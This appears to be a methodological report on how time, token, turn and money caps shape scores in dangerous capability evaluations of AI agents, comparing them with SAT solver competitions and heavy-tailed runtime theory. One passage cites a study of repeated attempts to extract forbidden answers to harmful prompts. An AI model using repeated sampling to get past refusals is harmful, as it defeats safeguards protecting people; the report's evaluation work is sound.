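# Time and compute limits in dangerous capability evaluations

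## What these evaluations measure and why every run has a limit

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. AI developers and government institutes use the results to decide what safeguards a system needs. Most of these tests give the system a set of hard problems and stop each attempt at a limit on text, steps, time or money. The limit affects how many problems the system solves, so a low score can mean that the system lacks the capability or that the evaluator stopped it too early.

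*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats a model's capability as dangerous when it weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. The same model can pose quite different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state programme, because each starts with different money, staff and equipment.

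Several developers have set danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they have committed to extra safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among these developers. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a model reaches the "high" level for cyber attacks in Microsoft's framework if it gives an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful help in carrying out highly disruptive attacks. No test measures this kind of help directly, so evaluators set tasks that resemble parts of an attack and count how many the model completes.

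### The parts of an evaluation

Cybench, a typical cyber test, is a set of 39 problems from four hacking competitions. Each problem is a task, meaning it comes with a way to check success. A string of characters, called the flag, is hidden in an isolated computer environment, and submitting it solves the task.

The system that attempts the task is called an agent, and it consists of a model and a scaffold. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a short word or a piece of one. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench with a scaffold that let the model run commands and Python programs, returned the output, and prompted it for the next step. Each call to the model is a turn, and each attempt at a task from start to stop is a run. Each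 model had three runs at each task, for a total of 117 runs, and could submit up to three answers per run.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests autonomous software work in the same way, using more than a hundred automatically checked tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then uses the agent's successes and failures to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%.

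### Why runs need a cap

A run ends by itself if the model succeeds, but otherwise it may never end. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, gives two reasons for a cap. A model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing, or start a command that takes extremely long or hangs forever. The evaluator usually cannot tell whether a model is stuck or just needs more time. For example, a model that has searched for a flag for a thousand turns may find it on the next turn or not at all.

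Another reason to cap runs is money, since without a cap there would be no maximum cost to budget for. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed cyber tests that gave each model five runs at each of 71 tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. One model could therefore use at most 17.75 billion tokens, which would cost $17,750 at an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens.

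Evaluators also have deadlines. METR starts six runs per task, about 1,000 in total. These should take about a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and the need to check results extend the work to at least one or two weeks. A few runs without a cap could delay the whole set.

Caps differ widely from one evaluation to the next:

- A joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes, which *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes, began with 2.5 million tokens per run.
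- *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) allowed 10 hours and 5 million tokens, with cheaper kinds of token counting for less.
- *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allowed 150 steps for attacks on websites, 500 for longer attacks inside a network, and two hours of clock time for either.

When a run reaches the cap, the evaluation software scores whatever the agent has produced by then. UK AISI notes that the result is nearly always "incorrect". In the final percentage, a run that was one step from success therefore counts the same as one that was making no progress.

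### Solver competitions

Computer scientists met this difficulty long before there were AI agents. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)" is true whenever y is true, so it is satisfiable. If "and (not y)" is added, no choice of x and y makes the formula true, so the solver should report that it is unsatisfiable. Two variables allow only four combinations, but 300 variables allow about 10<sup>90</sup>, far too many to try one by one. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) lists automated planning and the generation of test patterns for hardware among the early uses of SAT solvers, which now have thousands of uses.

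The SAT Competition has compared these programs regularly since 2002. Each solver gets one run at each task, a formula that the competition calls an instance. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 solvers attempted 400 instances in the main track, with a timeout of 5,000 seconds, and that the winner solved 327. The organisers rank solvers by a penalised average of running time, so both speed and the number of solved instances count. The 2026 main track has the same timeout (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*).

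Solver competitions closely resemble cyber evaluations. Both set hard tasks, check success mechanically and cap each run. Both also produce censored runs, which are stopped by the cap, so we know only that they would have taken longer. Solver researchers have decades of data on how results depend on the cap, and they take it for granted that a count of solved instances means little unless the limit and the hardware are reported with it. In the 2026 competition, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the competing research group SAtRes, the best single-threaded solver solved 276 instances within 5,000 seconds each. The group's own parallel solver solved 300 within 1,000 seconds on 32 cores, and 301 within 200 seconds on 800 cores.

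### Where the comparison breaks

Agents commonly give wrong answers, which are rare among solvers. The SAT Competition disqualifies a solver for a single wrong answer, and Froleyks and colleagues report that this happened to six of 64 entries in the 2020 main track. When a solver leaves an instance unsolved, it has usually run out of time or memory, but agents often fail with most of their budget unused. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether each submission was right and stopped any agent that kept submitting essentially the same answer. That rule ended 31.0% of the runs, while only 0.3% used up their 30 million tokens.

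Agents can also refuse tasks. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it declined all 117 runs before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, with 106 refusals. It scored 87.2% in later runs, after the evaluators' account had passed an OpenAI verification check, although other conditions may also have changed. A higher cap would not have raised either of the low scores.

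Some agents stop well before they reach their limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's limit from 30 to 100 web searches per question, but its average use rose only from 13.8 to 14.2 searches. The agent stopped because it had an answer it treated as final or had found no way to continue. When the researchers showed it the remaining budget after every step, with advice on how to use it, accuracy at the 100-search limit rose from 12.6% to 14.6%.

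That result suggests that agents adapt to a limit they know about, but a more tightly controlled experiment found no such benefit. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a token cap and either told them about it or added an irrelevant sentence of the same length to their instructions. The agents that knew about the cap solved 57.9% of runs and the others 60.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The irrelevant sentence alone raised success by 7.2 percentage points over no added sentence, and Liu and colleagues had no comparable control. The results may also differ because the search agents had budget to spare and quit too soon, so a reminder could help them. The coding agents had room for only about two attempts, and many hit the cap whether or not they knew about it. Evaluators should therefore record whether the agent knew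 its limit, without assuming that the knowledge helps.

This may affect solvers to some extent too. The organisers of the 2020 SAT Competition mistakenly advertised a memory limit of 24 gigabytes when 128 were available, and Froleyks and colleagues suspect, without firm evidence, that some solvers limited their memory use as a result.

Finally, a competition's cap is a rule that all entrants follow, but the attackers a danger evaluation is meant to anticipate are not bound by its cap. The organisers cut the parallel track's timeout from 5,000 to 1,000 seconds in 2025, and the competition could still rank entrants under equal conditions. A danger evaluation has to establish a level of capability and compare it with a threshold. An attacker chooses how much to spend, and can start again after a failure or run many copies at once.

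### The cap as a confound

A confound is an outside factor that affects a result in a way an observer cannot separate from the effect under study. In a comparison of models, a time or compute limit is a confound when it affects the models' scores differently.

Let the success curve F(b) be the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used budget b. If the evaluator stops every run at cap c, and the agent does not change its behaviour because of the cap, the score is F(c). The reported difference between models A and B is F<sub>A</sub>(c) − F<sub>B</sub>(c). If that difference is the same at every c, the cap lowers both scores but does not affect the comparison. If it changes with c, the reported difference depends on the choice of cap as well as on the models. Statisticians would call this an interaction when both models have the same cap, and would keep "confound" for cases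 in which the caps differ too. This report uses "confound" for both because in either case the reader can mistake an effect of the evaluator's choice of cap for a property of the model.

The effect of a cap on the score is well established. Nabi and colleagues compared capped and uncapped runs on the same 136 small repair tasks. A cap of 1,532 tokens per run, the middle of the three they used, reduced success from 73.5% to 53.5%. That cap is small, so the drop may not be the same size in evaluations with millions of tokens.

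The effect also varies with a model's token use and spending. Kassianik and colleagues replayed finished Cybench runs as if each had stopped after spending $0.80. Compared with that cutoff, the full $2.10 budget added 2.6 percentage points to the score of GPT-5.5, which had solved most of its tasks cheaply, and 18.8 points to that of Claude Opus 4.8. This reduced GPT-5.5's lead from 35.9 points to 19.6.

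A cap on clock time is tighter for slower models. In two hours, a model that writes 100 tokens per second can produce 720,000 tokens, while one that writes 25 per second can produce only 180,000. The effect of a limit also depends on the model's release date, since newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

Two hypothetical models show how large this effect can be. Model A works quickly and rarely solves a task that it hasn't solved within a million tokens. Model B plans, tests its work and recovers from mistakes, which takes more tokens. Each model attempts each of 100 tasks once.

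| Cap per run | Tasks solved by A | Tasks solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 50 | 30 |
| 5 million tokens | 55 | 52 |
| 20 million tokens | 56 | 75 |

Model A leads model B by 20 tasks at 1 million tokens but trails it by 19 at 20 million. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 60 tasks. With a cap of 5 million tokens, neither model would reach 60, so B would go without the extra safeguards even though it solves at least 60 tasks with 20 million tokens.

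### Three purposes and their budgets

Both rankings of A and B are correct, and which one matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. McFadyen and colleagues link different budgets to different uses of a result.

One use is to estimate what a well-funded actor, such as a state or a large criminal group, could achieve, which requires a budget as large as that actor might plausibly spend. If the score is still rising at the cap, it is only a lower bound. For this purpose, B is the more capable model, and the row for 1 million tokens is nearly irrelevant.

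Another purpose is to find out what a model can do cheaply, and so how many people could make use of it. A low cap, set in money, suits this purpose. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 91.5% of its Cybench runs for no more than $0.80 each, which would deter almost nobody. In the invented example, A is the greater concern at low budgets. Such results go out of date quickly, however, because, as UK AISI points out, a falling price per token lets more people afford larger token budgets.

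A result can also help show how fast capability is growing, but only if evaluators give old and new models the same budgets, over a range wide enough to reveal what the new ones can do. If A were last year's model and B its successor, an evaluator who capped runs at 1 million tokens would report a decline of 20 tasks, while one who capped them at 20 million would report a gain of 19.

One set of long runs can sometimes serve all three purposes, since the evaluator can use the records to count what each agent had solved at any smaller budget. Kassianik and colleagues could do this because their agents did not know the cost limit. If an agent knows its limit and paces itself to fit, its first million tokens under a cap of 20 million may look different from a run capped at one million, so the evaluator has to test the smaller budget separately.

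## Expect running times to differ by orders of magnitude

A cap has little effect on a score if almost every successful run finishes far below it, but a large effect if many runs would have succeeded soon after it. An evaluator choosing a cap therefore needs to know how widely running times vary. A run's running time is the amount of the capped quantity, usually tokens, that it uses before it succeeds. Research in the 1990s on solvers showed that running times can differ by a factor of 100,000 or more across repeated runs at the same task.

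### Ten thousand runs at one puzzle

In *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) reported that the running times of some solvers have heavy tails, meaning that extremely long runs are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. They believed this was the first such finding in a purely computational setting. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) studied the phenomenon more fully in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*.

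One of their test problems was quasigroup completion, which resembles sudoku. The solver receives a square grid with some cells filled and has to fill the rest so that each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. It uses backtrack search, which fills one cell at a time and, when it reaches a contradiction, undoes recent choices and tries others. The researchers measured running time by counting these backtracks. They also let the solver choose at random between options that its rules ranked equally, so two runs on the same grid could take different paths.

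They ran this solver 10,000 times on a single 11-by-11 grid with 30% of its cells filled. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had found no solution after 1,000,000. The unfinished runs would eventually have found a solution, because this type of search always does if one exists.

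As the researchers added more runs on the grid, the median number of backtracks quickly settled at 1, but the average never settled because a single very long run could shift it.

Gomes and colleagues attributed the long runs to early mistakes. In many of these problems, a few critical choices largely determine the rest, so a solver that gets them right at the start can easily complete the solution. If it gets one wrong, it may try an enormous number of ways to make the remaining choices, none of which can work, before it returns to the mistake. With 30 two-way choices remaining, there are about a billion combinations to rule out. The researchers offered this as an intuitive explanation and had not yet formalised it.

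The tail also depends on the solver. Some problems that had seemed exceptionally hard became easy on some runs once the researchers added a little randomness to the solver, so they were hard partly because the original program suited them poorly. Running times had no heavy tail on problems with no solution, or when the researchers tried a different method, local search, on a logistics problem.

### Heavy tails and long tails

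Let T be the running time, so that P(T > t) is the share of runs still unfinished after an amount t. The distribution has a heavy tail if, for large t,

P(T > t) ~ C·t<sup>−a</sup>,

where C is a positive constant and a lies between 0 and 2. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail. The variance is infinite whenever a is below 2, and the mean is infinite too if a is at or below 1. This is because the mean equals the total area under the curve P(T > t), and for such values of a the curve falls so slowly that the area has no limit.

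Gomes and colleagues estimated a for eight combinations of problem and solver, and every value was below 1, ranging from 0.10 to 0.67. They usually had to stop runs at a million backtracks, so they adapted the standard estimation method to allow for censored runs. No real solver of this kind has an infinite mean, because it has only finitely many combinations to try. They acknowledged this but noted that the limit is usually far beyond any budget anyone would use. In practice, when the estimated mean is infinite, the measured average will depend on the number of runs and on the cap.

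Other solvers have running times with long tails that are not heavy in this sense. Wörz and Lorenz (2021) studied local search, which starts with a random value for every variable in a formula and changes one value at a time. They made 5,000 versions of each formula by adding statements that follow logically from it, which leaves the solutions unchanged. They solved each version 100 times and recorded the average number of changes. These averages closely followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Because each data point averages 100 runs, the result describes how the wording of a problem affects its difficulty but doesn't show how much single runs vary.

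A lognormal distribution is long-tailed, which means that the longer a run has lasted, the closer the probability that it will last any given further time gets to 1, but its mean and variance are finite. In most cases where the lognormal curve fitted poorly, very hard versions were more common than it predicted. Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, later fitted a slightly different distribution that approaches the lognormal, and proved that it approximately describes the running times of one simple local search algorithm. They also proved that restarting after a suitable time reduces the average running time of any algorithm whose running times are long-tailed.

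Heavy and lognormal tails are hard to tell apart in capped runs. The table compares two invented distributions, each with half its runs unfinished at 1 million tokens. In the lognormal distribution, one standard deviation is a factor of ten.

| Budget in tokens | Unfinished, heavy tail with a = 0.5 | Unfinished, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 16% | 16% |
| 100 million | 5% | 2.3% |
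| 1 billion | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The lognormal distribution has a mean of about 14 million tokens, and the other has an infinite mean. An evaluator who capped runs at 10 million tokens could hardly tell the two distributions apart.

### How differences between tasks produce a heavy tail

Gomes and colleagues ran one problem thousands of times to separate luck within a problem from differences between problems. An evaluation score combines both, since the success curve F(b) counts runs on many tasks. Combining tasks can create a heavy tail even if no single task has one.

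The hazard of a run is the chance that it succeeds in the next small step, given that it has not succeeded yet. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard λ per token. The share of runs at that task still unfinished after t tokens is then e<sup>−λt</sup>, which falls quickly and gives a finite mean of 1/λ. Now suppose that λ differs between tasks and follows a Gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. Its density is b<sup>a</sup>λ<sup>a−1</sup>e<sup>−bλ</sup>/Γ(a), where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Averaging the unfinished share over all tasks gives

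P(T > t) = ∫ e<sup>−λt</sup> · b<sup>a</sup>λ<sup>a−1</sup>e<sup>−bλ</sup>/Γ(a) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity.

The two exponentials combine into e<sup>−(b+t)λ</sup>, and the integral of λ<sup>a−1</sup>e<sup>−(b+t)λ</sup> is Γ(a)/(b+t)<sup>a</sup>. Therefore

P(T > t) = (b/(b+t))<sup>a</sup>.

When t is much larger than b, this is approximately b<sup>a</sup>·t<sup>−a</sup>, which is a heavy tail if a is below 2.

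For example, if a is 0.5 and b is 1 million tokens, the average hazard is 0.5 per million tokens. If every task had exactly this hazard, about 0.005% of runs would be unfinished after 20 million tokens, compared with 22% in the mixed set. Each task's hazard is constant, but the hazard of the combined set is a/(b+t), which falls over time because the easy tasks are solved early and the remaining runs are increasingly on hard ones.

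This also explains a pattern in repeated sampling, where a model attempts each problem many times and solves it if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1−p)<sup>k</sup>, which falls exponentially as k grows. But earlier studies found that the average over many problems often improved much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to get forbidden answers to 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts.

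They then proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law k<sup>−b</sup> exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p<sup>b−1</sup>. (This b is not the Gamma rate above.) The Gamma density has the same form near zero, so in both cases the tail depends on how many tasks are nearly impossible. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of the same result. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow a power law. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the average's decline.

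Predicting success at much larger numbers of attempts is less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual problems, which was about ten times as accurate on simulated data as fitting a line to the average. But *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this method consistently underestimates those success rates. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), no fitting method can determine the success rate for more than ten attempts from ten attempts at each problem, even with an unlimited supply of problems. A model that fails a problem ten times may have a 1% chance of success per attempt, in which case it would almost certainly solve the problem within 1,000 attempts, or it may have no chance at all.

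### Running times of AI agents

Repeating the quasigroup experiment with an AI agent would be expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run with a cap of 50 million tokens, so 10,000 runs at one task would cost about $100,000. The available studies have far fewer runs per task.

Token counts suggest that agents vary less between runs than backtrack solvers do, and that differences between tasks matter more. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) measured the token use of eight models on coding problems, with four runs per problem. The longest run at a problem generally used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, whereas the averages for different problems had a long tail of very high values. If each problem had a constant hazard, the longest of four runs would typically take about ten times as long as the shortest,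 and all four would fall within a factor of two only 3% of the time. A constant hazard, as in the Gamma example, therefore seems to produce too much variation between runs to describe single coding problems. However, these token counts include failed runs, and a coding agent can end a run by submitting a wrong answer, so they do not directly measure the time to success.

Success and failure show a similar pattern in METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the model succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Many of these tasks are therefore either reliably solvable or reliably too hard for a given model.

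Neither result rules out very long runs on tasks that require a search. An agent looking for a way into a network might follow a false lead for millions of tokens, much as a backtracking solver explores every branch below an early mistake. Measuring how often this happens would take many long runs of the same task.

A success curve gives more direct evidence about running times, though it combines all tasks. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, up to 50 million tokens. The curve therefore has roughly the form F(t) = A + B ln t, where t is the number of tokens and A and B are constants. Its slope, B/t, is the density of running times, so about as many runs succeed between 1 and 2 million tokens as between 20 and 40 million.

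Suppose the successful runs in an evaluation are spread in this way from 1 million to 50 million tokens. The density is 1/(t ln 50), with t in millions. The median is the square root of 1 × 50, or about 7.1 million tokens, and the mean is (50 − 1)/ln 50, or about 12.5 million. A cap of 10 million tokens would be above the median but still cut off 41% of the successes.

Such a curve shows that running times vary widely, but it does not establish a heavy tail. The straight part of the curve must end because F cannot exceed 1, and the tail depends on what happens at larger budgets. If 40% of runs had succeeded by 1 million tokens and 70% by 50 million, the same line would reach 100% at 2.5 billion. The curve could flatten long before that if the model cannot solve the remaining tasks at any budget. It could also approach 100% slowly, with either a heavy or a lognormal tail, since the middle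 of a wide lognormal distribution looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale. McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of more tokens varied sharply between sets of tasks and that some curves reached a plateau, so a straight line in one evaluation is weak evidence about the next.

### The half-life model

A better-known theory of agent performance also uses hazards, but they are hazards of failing, and time is measured in the minutes a skilled human would need for the task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of these minutes. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2<sup>−t/h</sup>, where h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. One possible reason is that a long task consists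 of many subtasks, and the agent has to complete all of them.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is 0.32 times its 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two.

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's model by fitting a Weibull distribution, which replaces the constant hazard with one that can rise or fall. A shape parameter of 1 gives Ord's model, and a smaller value means that the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this evidence and abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The Weibull curve and METR's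 curve fit about equally well, even though an agent's 99% time horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve.

But a falling hazard in data from many tasks does not show that the hazard falls within each task. The Gamma calculation applies here too, with failure in place of success and human minutes in place of tokens. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival explanation that treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. With the usual formula for such ratings, an agent succeeds with probability h/(h+t). The Gamma mixture gives the same formula when a is 1 and b is h, so success rates by task length cannot distinguish this explanation from Ord's original one with hazards that vary between tasks. Zhao proved more generally that a Weibull shape below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant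 or rising hazard within tasks.

Repeated runs give more information about whether the hazard of failing is constant during a task. If each task has its own constant hazard, two runs of a task of length t both succeed as often as one run succeeds at length 2t. Zhao compared pairs of runs in two releases of METR's data. For all five leading models in the older release, both runs succeeded more often than a constant hazard would imply, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five leading models that had enough runs from separate batches. But the result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks whose length was measured by timing people. None of the main analyses found evidence of a falling hazard.

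Even the evidence for a rising hazard assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task with the same content, which is not always true. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations, with eight runs for each of 100 chains. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. A second model also did worse on the shared steps of longer chains. These were not agent tasks, so the effect may differ in size in METR's data, but the hazard within an agent's task remains unknown. Zhao recommends using tasks of different lengths that begin in the same way, and checking whether runs are still correct at fixed points.

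The token cap also affects these estimates. Tasks that take people longer usually take an agent more tokens, so a low cap stops more runs on long tasks than on short ones and makes success fall faster with task length. In AISI's cyber tests, raising the cap lengthened the models' estimated time horizons.

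## Decide what to limit: tokens, turns, clock time or money

Whether a cap is set in time, tokens or money can change which model scores highest. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran six models on 26 long engineering tasks under a series of time limits. With the full limit of 4 to 18 hours per task, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest. At equal token use, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at every token count its runs reached. At equal cost, GPT-6.1 Sol led from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt.

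### Clock time

A cap on clock time gives every agent the same number of hours. That suits questions about speed, such as whether an attacker could finish before a network's owner noticed. But those hours include time spent waiting in the model provider's queue, on network delays and on running the agent's commands, so a score can fall just because a server was busy.

To convert a time limit into tokens, suppose the model writes w tokens per turn at s tokens per second, then waits u seconds for a command to finish. It completes about T/(w/s + u) turns in T seconds. The table assumes an 8-hour limit (28,800 seconds) and 1,000 tokens per turn.

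| Generation speed | Tokens written, 15-second commands | Tokens written, 5-minute commands |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second | 1,152,000 | 92,000 |
| 25 tokens per second | 523,000 | 84,000 |

Under the same time limit, a model that is four times as fast writes 2.2 times as many tokens when commands are short, but only about 10% more when commands are long, because both models then spend most of their time waiting. A time limit can therefore correspond to very different token budgets, depending on the model and the task. These figures are upper bounds, since an agent may stop early. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), longer time limits greatly improved coding agents' results, but their token use did not rise in proportion.

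McFadyen and colleagues converted limits using recorded runs instead. For each run, they counted the tokens used before a leaderboard's time or turn limit would have stopped it. They averaged these counts for each model and took the median across models. This gives a realistic typical figure, but a single figure hides the differences between fast and slow models.

Clock limits also favour fast scaffolds. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, than with a simpler one, Terminus-2. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so most of Codex's apparent advantage was speed. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

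### CPU time in solver competitions

Solver researchers often limit CPU time, which is the total time processor cores spend on a program. A program that keeps four cores busy for 10 seconds uses 40 seconds of CPU time, while one waiting for a disk uses almost none. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2017) argue in *Reliable benchmarking* that clock time alone often does not allow a meaningful comparison, because some programs use several cores and others only one.

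CPU time is harder to measure. At a software verification competition in 2013, the organisers' first figures for one program were far too low because they left out helper processes that the program had started. The organisers found the error by chance and had to repeat the runs. Someone evaluating an AI agent could make the same mistake if the agent hands work to other agents and the evaluation software doesn't count their tokens.

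Even CPU time depends on the hardware. Beyer and colleagues measured a verification program on 2,414 tasks, which took 16 hours of CPU time when two copies ran on separate cores and 25 hours when they shared a core. Eight copies on separate cores of the same processor needed 22% more CPU time than a single copy, because they competed for memory and cache.

Clock time works better as a limit when whoever runs the test controls the machines. In the *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, each solver has a clock limit and a four-core processor to itself (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026). An AI evaluator who uses a model through its provider's servers does not control those machines and cannot measure the processor time used on them. The nearest substitute for processor time is a count of tokens.

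Competitions also use clock time for parallel solvers, since people use many cores to get an answer sooner. For the 2025 SAT Competition, Codel and colleagues plotted sequential results in CPU time and parallel results in clock time. Even with the parallel timeout cut to 1,000 seconds, the best parallel solver solved 337 instances, ten more than the best sequential solver did in 5,000 seconds.

So a shorter clock limit can come with more computation. Under the 2026 limits that SAtRes lists, a sequential solver had 5,000 core-seconds per instance and a parallel solver on 32 cores had 32,000. A solver on 800 cores had 160,000, although its clock limit was 200 seconds.

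### Turns

A cap on turns limits how many times an agent can act and see the result. It is easy to apply, and server speed does not affect it, but it favours models that do more in each turn.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 reports that Fable 5 solved 33.8% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4%, but that Sol took more actions and used about half as many tokens. A tight cap on turns would probably hurt Sol more, and a tight cap on tokens would probably hurt Fable more.

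Kassianik and colleagues found that most models gained little on Cybench after about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving tasks after more than 800. A cap of 100 calls would have had little effect on most of the models but would have excluded the tasks DeepSeek solved later.

Turns also differ greatly in size. An agent can try one password per turn, or write a script that tries 10,000 passwords and run it in a single turn.

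### Tokens

A token cap limits how much text a model can process regardless of server speed, so evaluators can apply the same cap years later on different hardware. But the amount of text and computation per token varies between models. If one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,300, the second can process 23% less text under the same cap. A larger model also usually does more computation per token.

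Token counts depend even more on the treatment of repeated input. At each turn, the scaffold normally sends the whole conversation back to the model. Providers often cache the part that the model has already processed and charge less for it. Suppose the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per turn. After n turns, the total including repeats is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1).

A cap of 5 million tokens stops the run after 70 turns if repeated input counts, but the run can last 2,500 turns if only new tokens count and the scaffold shortens the conversation when it gets too long. Two evaluations with a "5-million-token cap" can therefore differ more than 30-fold in the number of turns they allow.

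### Money

A cap on money sets the most a user would have to pay, so it suits questions about who could afford an attack. It favours models with low prices. In OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens per attempt than Claude Fable 5.2 (88.8 million against 210.7 million) but cost more ($235 against $105).

Prices per token vary widely on Terminal-Bench 4.0 too. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists a run of the whole benchmark that used 21.6 billion tokens and cost $9,600, or $0.44 per million tokens. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 11.1 billion tokens for $1,300, or $0.12 per million.

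The main weakness of a money cap is that prices change. If a provider halves its prices, a $10 cap allows twice as many tokens, and the score may rise even though the model hasn't changed. Evaluators can record new input, cached input and output tokens separately so that others can recalculate the cost at later prices. They also have to decide which expenses to include. Liu and colleagues added the fees for web searches to the cost of tokens, whereas Cole and colleagues left out hardware, although seven of their tasks gave the agent a graphics processor for the whole run.

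Tokens are usually the best unit for the main cap in an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve, because the result does not depend on server load or current prices. Whatever the main unit, the evaluator also needs a limit on clock time, because a command that hangs forever uses no tokens. This limit should be long enough that it rarely stops an agent that is still working.

### Hidden limits

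Most evaluations have other limits that can end or restrict a run before it reaches the main cap. One is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process in one call. When the conversation approaches this size, the scaffold has to summarise it or delete parts. Buchanan and colleagues found that Terminus-2 sometimes started its summary too late to leave room for another turn, so for two models they had it summarise when 131,000 tokens were left instead of 8,000.

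Each call also has an output limit. For the same two models it was 8,192 tokens, so a model that reasoned at length could reach it before giving a command, even with millions of tokens left in its total budget.

Evaluators often combine several limits. One of the two scaffolds in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) stopped agents after 120 commands, $5, 2,400 seconds or three malformed replies in a row, and limited each command to 120 seconds. Rules against repetition can matter even more, as they did when McFadyen and colleagues tested agents on SWE-Bench Pro.

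When an evaluation sets several limits, it may be unclear which one is lowering the score. In *Codoku* (2026), a test of reasoning about programs, 784 unsuccessful runs hit a limit while the agent was still working. The researchers then doubled the limits on time, cost and requests for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved eight more of 54 cases. Because they changed all three limits at once, the result does not show which one had prevented those eight successes.

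Memory limits can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.4% to 57.9% by repairing the test environments. One repair stopped a task from running out of memory when it used too many processor cores at once.

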